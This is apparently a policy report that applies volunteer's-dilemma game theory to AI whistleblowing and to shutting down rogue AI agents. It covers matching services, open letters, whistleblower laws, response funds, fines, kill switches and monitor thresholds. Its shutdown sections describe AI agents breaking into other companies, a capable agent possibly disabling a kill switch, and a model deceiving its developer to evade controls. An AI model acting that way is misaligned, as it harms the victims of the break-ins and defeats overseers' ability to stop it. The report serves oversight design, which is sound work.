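Psst, a nonprofit founded by lawyers in 2024, tries to spare insiders from having to speak up first. Employees put information into an encrypted online "safe" and can either talk to a lawyer straight away or ask Psst to do nothing until someone else raises a similar concern. TIME reports that Psst's lawyers look for matches using details such as the employer and subject, and put two people in touch only if both agree. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder, calls the obstacle the "first mover problem": several insiders may share a worry but never find out because nobody wants to voice it first.

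The Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard has built prototype tools that would reduce the need to trust the lawyers. One splits each encrypted report into fragments and spreads them across independent servers, which release them only when enough matching reports have arrived. Another lets employees prove where they work without giving their names. They email an innocuous message, such as a grocery list containing a unique code, from their work address, and a server checks the email's cryptographic signature.

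Suppose a matching service holds each report until a second one matches it. Depositing a report carries no penalty until then, when each depositor loses 0.2. If only two engineers know about the danger, neither can leave the job to the other, since nothing comes out unless both deposit. Each may as well deposit, and the danger comes to light. If ten know, each can hope that two others will do it. In the mixed equilibrium, each deposits 27.5% of the time, and fewer than two do so 19% of the time. That is slightly worse than the 16.7% failure rate when one open report is enough. But if speaking jointly cuts each person's loss to 0.04, the failure rate falls to 2.8%. On these figures, which are also original to this report, a matching service is most reliable when very few people know. In larger groups, its reliability depends on whether reporting together actually reduces each person's loss.

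Some evidence suggests that it is. Gibson told TIME that whistleblowers tended to fare better in groups, and cited a group of former Microsoft employees whom Psst represents. They had disclosed that the company was selling its AI to oil companies while promoting it as a way to cut emissions, and Microsoft could not immediately tell which of them was the source. This evidence comes from the experience of one lawyer, who runs Psst.

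Several risks remain. A lawyer at Psst holds the key to the safe, so an opponent could sue to obtain it. Verification can confirm that someone works at a company, but not that their concern is sincere, so managers could try to learn about a report by having a loyal employee file a matching one. Two engineers might also describe the same danger under different headings and never be matched. And nobody learns of the danger while a report waits for a match, which is a serious drawback if an AI system could get out of control within days.

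### Signing a letter

The employees' petition on slowing down was an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. A copy of the public list from the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows that 867 people signed by name and 267 anonymously. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google.

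Most signers probably risked little. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes an estimate that about one in ten Anthropic employees had signed, so punishing the rest there would also have been impractical. Even so, nearly a quarter of first-day signers withheld their names. Some may have signed before they knew their employer's position, or may have worried about future employers.

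An earlier letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was riskier to sign. It asked companies to stop punishing employees, including by interfering with their vested shares, for criticising them over risks. It had only 13 signers, all current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and The Hill reports that six of them were anonymous. The comparison with the 2026 letter fits the idea that people speak more freely when more of their colleagues do, but the 2024 letter accused employers of silencing staff, while the 2026 letter asked for something employers also wanted.

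Neither letter exposed a particular dangerous system, and one signature alone would have achieved little. The 2026 letter mainly showed employees how many others shared their concerns. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. If an engineer later discovers a hidden danger, colleagues who are known to be worried are more likely to offer support, but they also give the engineer a reason to wait, as generous companions did in Campos-Mercade's experiment.

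### Resigning with a warning

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, was one of the employees who signed by name. In September he resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left without any shares. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees must stay for six before any shares vest.

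Giving up his Anthropic shares made Coxon's warning more believable, because he no longer had a stake in making the company's technology sound powerful. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that he kept his shares in OpenAI. That gives him an interest in a competitor, but he criticised both companies. Earlier researchers who left AI companies over safety had typically stayed until their shares vested.

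Coxon took this loss by leaving, and it is not clear that he had to leave in order to speak. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him while still working there. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Agreeing with Coxon may have been safer than going first, or Anthropic may tolerate this kind of statement from anyone.

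Coxon also did not reveal hidden wrongdoing. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to win would lead to. His resignation therefore drew attention to a danger the companies had already acknowledged. An employee with evidence of a concealed danger faces a harder choice, because publishing the evidence could bring a lawsuit and resigning first would cut off access to more.

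### What the law protects

The 2024 letter said that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal acts, but many AI risks are not yet regulated. Newer laws fill part of that gap. The table covers SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026; the EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026; and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025.

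| Law | Reports it covers | Cost it lowers | Cost it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act, reported to authorities or to managers who can investigate | Retaliation, gagging clauses, and legal fees for those who win | Any risk from going to the press; most staff outside safety roles |
| EU directive | Breaches of the AI Act, reported internally or to authorities, and in some cases publicly | Retaliation, and the burden of proving it | Dangers that break no rule |
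| US bill | Breaches of federal law and serious dangers, reported to managers, regulators or Congress | Dismissal, through reinstatement and double back pay; contracts that waive these rights | Any risk from going to the press |

SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. The law also requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The EU directive goes furthest in protecting public statements. It covers someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act, or who reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent.

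None of these laws can make another company hire a whistleblower, and a court may take years to restore lost pay. But they reduce losses that speaking together does not. In the example, each speaker loses 0.1 permanently and another 0.1 only when speaking alone. If the law halves the permanent loss, the chance that all ten engineers stay silent falls from 8.7% to 4.0%.

Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that financial rewards can lead more people to come forward. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees named as whistleblowers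 in the study, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties significantly changed.

Similar rewards would be hard to set up for AI. The existing ones are paid from money the government recovers after a fraud, but an engineer who exposes a dangerous system in time may prevent the damage that would have led to a payment. American fraud law also generally bars later lawsuits over the same fraud once one person has filed. A similar rule for AI would give engineers a reason to report quickly but discourage them from waiting for a colleague to join them.

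## Which arrangements get someone to act without inviting false alarms?

The most promising arrangement is to make one company responsible, give it a deputy, and tell it to act as soon as two independent observers report the danger. Other arrangements reduce what a company loses by acting or increase what it loses by waiting. In Diekmann's model they make action more likely, but most of them also lead companies to act on weaker evidence.

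Suppose ten cloud companies can each cancel the rogue agent's shared password. Ending the break-ins is worth $10 million to each company, and cancelling the password costs $2 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b) is 0.2. In the mixed equilibrium, nobody acts 16.7% of the time. The figures below are original calculations unless a source is named.

### Naming one responder

If the ten companies agree that company A will act, N is effectively 1, so A cancels the password. If they also split the $2 million cost equally, each ends up with $9.8 million, compared with an expected $8 million in the mixed equilibrium. Naming a safety lead similarly helped some of Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents.

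Suppose company A fails to act 10% of the time, perhaps because hackers have locked it out of its systems. If the other nine see this immediately, they face a volunteer's dilemma, and overall nobody acts in 1.6% of cases. If they can't see it, each thinks there is only a 10% chance that its help is needed. That is too low to justify spending $2 million to protect $10 million, so nobody steps in and the plan fails 10% of the time.

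A less reliable responder can be worse than none. If A fails 30% of the time and the others can't tell when it has failed, they occasionally step in, but nobody acts in 19% of cases. The companies could avoid this by requiring A to announce within an hour that it is acting, and passing the job to a named deputy if it doesn't. If A and the deputy each fail independently 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time.

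The developer is often the obvious choice to act first, because it knows the system best and may be the only company able to shut it down. But if the developer is also the source of the danger, it would have to admit fault, and it may not know that its own system is responsible, as OpenAI did not when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A cloud host makes a better backup than a second team at the developer, since the same intrusion or fear of embarrassment could keep both teams from acting.

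### Repaying the cost

Suppose a government fund repays half of what any company spends on cancelling the password. This reduces c/b to 0.1 and the chance that nobody acts to 7.7%. On average 2.3 companies act, so the fund pays about $2.3 million per incident. Repaying everything would remove the reason to wait, but all ten companies might then act, and the fund would have to pay $20 million.

Repayment also rewards carelessness if the developer of the rogue agent can claim it. A precaution that would have saved the developer $1 million in expected shutdown costs now saves only $500,000, so the developer may not take it. The fund could avoid this by refusing to pay the company that caused the danger, or by billing that company for the repayments.

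False alarms are a further problem. A company that is the only one able to act, and is unsure whether the agent is dangerous, will cancel the password if the chance of danger times $10 million exceeds $2 million, which means a chance above 20%. That threshold falls to 10% if the fund repays half the cost in every case, but to about 18% if the fund pays only when an inquiry confirms that the danger was real.

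| Arrangement | Chance that nobody acts when all ten know the danger is real | Chance of danger at which a company on its own would act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 20% |
| Half the cost repaid in every case | 7.7% | 10% |
| Half the cost repaid if the danger was real | 7.7% | 18% |
| Each company fined $10 million if the danger was real and nobody acted | 7.7% | 10% |

A fund that compensates companies only when the danger was real protects them as well in a clear emergency as one that pays for every shutdown, and it hardly lowers the standard of evidence they apply before acting in a doubtful case. But a system shut down in time may leave little proof of what it would have done, and companies that expect an inquiry to reject their claims will behave as if there were no fund.

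A lower standard can be acceptable. The company's own 20% threshold leaves out harm to the firms that the agent might attack, so the public might prefer the company to act at 10% or even 1%. But the threshold also leaves out harm to customers who depend on the agent, such as a hospital that would lose its booking system.

### Sharing a fixed reward

A fund can limit its bill by offering a single reward, shared among those who act. For the ten companies, a reward of $2.4 million has the same effect as repaying half of everyone's cost. The average payment is also the same, but the fund can never owe more than $2.4 million.

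Sharing a reward has a larger advantage when several hosts must act, because it can break the equilibrium in which everyone waits. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* shows that the total reward needs to be only slightly larger than what one volunteer loses by acting. A host that acts alone collects the whole reward, so it gains overall even if the group fails. Once a few hosts are acting for the reward, others have a reason to join them to secure the benefit.

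Suppose three of five hosts must shut down their copies, with the same benefit and cost. By the paper's formula, a shared reward of $2.1 million removes the equilibrium in which nobody acts and reduces the failure rate in the better equilibrium from 9.4% to 5.4%. This result assumes that hosts gradually move towards whichever choice has had the higher payoff, an assumption that fits repeated incidents better than a single emergency. The required reward rises with the number of hosts that must act.

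### Fining everyone if nobody acts

A government could instead fine each company $10 million if the danger was real and nobody acted. Each company then stands to lose $20 million rather than $10 million, so c/b again falls to 0.1 and the chance that nobody acts falls to 7.7%.

The fine doesn't make the companies worse off. Each still expects $8 million, because they lose more when everyone waits, but that happens less often, and the two effects cancel out. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) finds more generally that increasing the damage from failure makes success more likely, and that this can benefit society without harming the individual. Outside firms gain the most, because they share in the added safety and pay no fines.

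The fine works only if companies expect to pay it. If they think there is a 10% chance that a government would collect it, nobody acts in 15.0% of cases, hardly better than with no fine. They have good reason to doubt that it would, because the government would have to punish ten large companies at once, just after a disaster, when some might be close to bankruptcy and the country might need their help to recover.

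Fining companies for failing to act would also require deciding which of them could have acted. A company that had given up its access to the password could claim it had no power to stop the agent. Fines would then encourage companies to give up that power, unless the law also required them to keep it. And if three hosts must act, everyone waiting is still an equilibrium under the fine, because a host that acts alone pays both the cost of acting and the fine.

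### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger shuts the system down when a monitor detects certain behaviour, so nobody has to volunteer. It can fail, as OpenAI's kill switch did in September, and a capable agent may find a way to disable it. Even if the trigger always fires when it should, real emergencies are rare, so most shutdowns may still be false alarms.

Suppose a system becomes dangerous on one day in 1,000. The monitor detects 99% of real dangers and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe days, about 3.6 times a year. Only 9% of its alarms are then real. The ten companies together should still want the trigger, because each real alarm saves them $100 million and each shutdown costs $2 million, so they benefit as long as more than 2% of alarms are real. But the company that pays for the shutdowns gains only $10 million from each real alarm, so it would want at least 20% of them to be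 real. It therefore has a reason to make the trigger less sensitive or turn it off.

Two monitors that make independent errors would solve most of this problem. If the trigger requires both to raise an alarm, it catches 98% of real dangers, and 91% of its shutdowns are justified. Monitors built on the same model or reading the same logs would probably make many of the same mistakes, so adding a second one would help less.

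OpenAI requires staff to pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This lets people prevent a needless pause, but the run should still stop if they hesitate or wait for one another. The rule suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a training run, better than public accusations, which the accuser can't fully take back.

### Counting the volunteers

Any host can cancel a password, but finding hidden copies of an agent on many networks takes expertise. A host knows its own abilities better than a regulator does, so the regulator could ask for volunteers and draw lots among them, or among all the hosts if nobody comes forward. Goldlücke and Tröger's *The multiple-volunteers principle* shows that a regulator can often do better by asking for more volunteers than it needs.

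Under their two-volunteers rule, one volunteer does the job if at least two come forward. If fewer do, the job goes to someone who did not volunteer. The threshold can also be three, ten or any other number. Their model assumes that somebody must do the job, that nobody is paid, and that everyone cares who does it.

Asking for a single volunteer fails when the burden of the job outweighs the extra benefit of having the most able host do it instead of an average one. Even that host would rather leave the choice to chance, so nobody volunteers. Requiring several volunteers makes offering less risky. If the rule requires ten, a host that offers can be picked only if at least nine others also offer, so its chance of being picked is at most one in ten. Refusing becomes riskier, because the regulator will choose among those who refused if too few come forward.

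Goldlücke and Tröger prove that, in a group of at least four, any rule requiring at least two volunteers and at most two fewer than the group's size has an equilibrium in which everyone, including those who don't volunteer, does better than under a random draw. This holds however burdensome the job is. In a large group, requiring enough volunteers makes it almost certain that one of the most able members does the job.

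An earlier version, Goldlücke and Tröger's *The Multiple-Volunteers Principle* (2020), gives an example with a large group. A person's ability is the benefit everyone gets if that person does the job. Average ability is 1, the highest is 5 and the job costs 3. The table shows how often a volunteer does the job, and adds results from the same model for a cost of 5.

| Volunteers required | Job costs 3 | Job costs 5 |
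|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0% |
| 2 | 69% | 36% |
| 10 | 89% | 79% |

The 2020 paper gives 45% for the first figure, but solving its equilibrium condition gives 42%. In the remaining cases, someone of roughly average ability gets the job.

The rule requires a regulator that can force a host to act and will stick to the rule even when it looks foolish. If two volunteers are required and only one skilled host offers, the regulator must turn it down and conscript a host that refused. During an attack, the regulator would be tempted to accept the offer, and hosts that expected this would act as if one volunteer were enough. *The Multiple-Volunteers Principle for Assigning Unpleasant and Pleasant Tasks* (Goldlücke and Tröger, 2023 version) argues that urgency helps the regulator keep to the rule, since there is no time to renegotiate. It also considers drawing lots among everyone when too few volunteer,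 which is easier to defend. But with a lottery, again no one volunteers if the job is burdensome enough.

Counting volunteers therefore beats asking for any volunteer when skill matters, the job is expensive and the regulator can compel a host to do it. It doesn't help when the job is to cancel a password and every host can do that equally well. If hosts care only about avoiding the job, no rule without payments can beat drawing lots. If payments are possible and the cost is known and the same for every host, the 2020 paper notes that it is simpler to ask all the hosts how able they are, choose the most able and repay that host's full cost.

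### Dividing the companies into teams

Companies that can't agree on one responder may still agree in small groups. Suppose the ten companies form teams, and each team decides together whether to act, then draws lots to choose which member will. A team of five weighs a cost of $2 million against a total benefit of $50 million, so it acts far more readily than a single company.

| Teams | Companies in each | Chance that nobody acts | Total expected payoff |
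|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 16.7% | $80 million |
| 5 | 2 | 5.6% | $90 million |
| 2 | 5 | 0.16% | $96 million |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | $98 million |

The last column shows that, as with whistleblowers, only the number of teams affects the total. Konrad adds that coordination may become more expensive as teams grow, which can make very large teams a mistake and favours teams of roughly equal size. For example, if coordinating a team of s companies costs $50,000 times s², two teams of five do slightly better than one of ten ($93.5 million against $93 million).

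Teams need neither a fund nor a regulator, and they work better than asking for any volunteer, as long as the member chosen by lot does its part. A contract with a large penalty for refusing could ensure this. Competition law may be an obstacle, since rivals would be agreeing on which customers to cut off.

### When one mistaken actor is enough

Most of these arrangements assume that the danger is real. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the opposite problem. When each member of a group can take a harmful action alone, the action happens if even one of them wrongly thinks it is a good idea. The chance of this rises with the size of the group, even if everyone means well.

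Suppose each actor has a 2% chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, independently of the others, and acts on that judgment. The chance that at least one among N actors acts wrongly is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 18% for ten actors and 64% for fifty. For ten actors to be no more likely to act wrongly than one, each would have to cut its error rate from 2% to 0.2%.

The volunteer's dilemma gives some protection against false alarms. An actor that sees danger and assumes the other nine see it too acts only 16.4% of the time, which cuts the chance of a wrongful shutdown from 18% to 3%. If an arrangement stops actors from waiting for each other but doesn't improve their judgement, the chance rises back to 18%.

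Whether too little action or too much is the greater problem depends largely on whom the action would harm. A developer or host that shuts down a profitable system loses substantial income, so it is likely to act too late. An outside researcher who publishes details of a flaw may lose almost nothing, while criminals who read them could harm thousands of people. There are also far more researchers than hosts. The usual concern should therefore be too few shutdowns and too much publication, although an employee who risks dismissal is closer to the host's position.

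Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this situation share their evidence, accept a group decision, or consider what it means that nobody else has acted. The last can backfire in a volunteer's dilemma, where the others may be silent only because they are waiting for someone else to act, so a host should ask them what they think.

### How many should have to agree?

Requiring two of the ten companies to agree reduces the chance of a wrongful shutdown from 18% to 1.6%. But if both must also bear the cost of acting, the companies are in a threshold game, where everyone waiting becomes an equilibrium. Even in the better equilibrium, with c/b at 0.2, the chance that too few act is 21%, compared with 16.7% when one was enough.

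The companies can avoid this by letting all ten report a danger at no cost to themselves and requiring the named responder to act once enough reports arrive. Nobody then saves money by keeping quiet. The remaining risk is that too few companies recognise the danger. The table assumes that they judge independently.

| Who must see danger before the responder acts | Safe system wrongly shut down | Obvious danger missed (each notices 60% of the time) | Subtle danger missed (each notices 20% of the time) |
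|---|---|---|---|
| The responder alone | 2% | 40% | 80% |
| Any one of ten | 18% | 0.01% | 11% |
| Any two of ten | 1.6% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Any three of ten | 0.1% | 1.2% | 68% |

Leaving the judgement to the responder catches the fewest real dangers. Requiring two reports does better in every column of the table, so the company that acts should not decide alone.

Whether to require one report or two depends on how easy the danger is to recognise. Suppose the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. If the danger would be obvious, acting on a single report is better only if missing the danger would be more than about 100 times as harmful as a wrongful shutdown. If the danger would be subtle, acting on a single report is better even when a miss would be somewhat less harmful than a wrongful shutdown. A rule could therefore require two reports for break-ins that every host can see in its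 traffic, but only one for a hidden flaw that takes months of testing to find. If only one reliable expert in ten is likely to find the flaw, a second report may come too late.

These benefits shrink if the companies share a source of error. If all ten rely on the same faulty alert, they are wrong together 2% of the time, and requiring two of them to agree doesn't lower that rate. Two reports from companies with separate monitoring are stronger evidence than ten that repeat one company's warning.

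The responder can also match its action to the evidence. One report might justify cutting the agent's network access for an hour, while a permanent shutdown would require two reports. A short pause limits the harm from a false alarm and gives other companies time to investigate.

### What the law requires

Existing laws on AI incidents mostly require developers to report them. They rarely require anyone to shut a system down.

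| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Duty to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | None automatically, but the European Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and organisations using a system that presents a risk must suspend it |
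| California's SB 53 | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, to the state | 72 hours | None |

The strongest duties apply to high-risk systems in the EU, but they cover uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure. A general-purpose coding agent that breaks into other companies would often fall outside them. The duties are also not yet in force, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives their new starting dates as December 2027 and August 2028. For general-purpose models, a voluntary EU code of practice adds firmer reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

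These reporting duties fall on one responder, so a developer can't excuse its silence by saying that others knew. But the deadlines are long for a fast-moving danger. If a system becomes impossible to contain at a rate of 10% a day, the chance of this happening is 10% within 24 hours, 26% within 72 hours and 78% within 15 days. The deadlines generally run from when the developer discovers the incident or concludes that one has occurred, so a developer that investigates slowly also reports late.

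SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Without an injury, an incident generally counts only if it does more than $1 billion of damage in certain ways, or if the model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal probably would not have qualified, based on the facts made public. Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to the state, not the victim.

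Under all these laws, the developer pays for reporting and for any shutdown, without reimbursement. The penalties for failing to report vary widely. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI's investigation of the July attack alone probably cost more than that, so these fines will hardly influence a large company that fears losing billions in business. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

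Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). An auditor could confirm that a kill switch works before anyone needs it. The accord is voluntary, however, so a company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no fine.

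Cloud hosts have no general duty under these laws to cancel a rogue agent's password, even when the developer does not respond. A host that cancels one may face breach-of-contract claims from customers. Legislators could remove that risk by protecting hosts that act on two independent reports. This would reduce c without a fund, while leaving hosts that act on a hunch liable.
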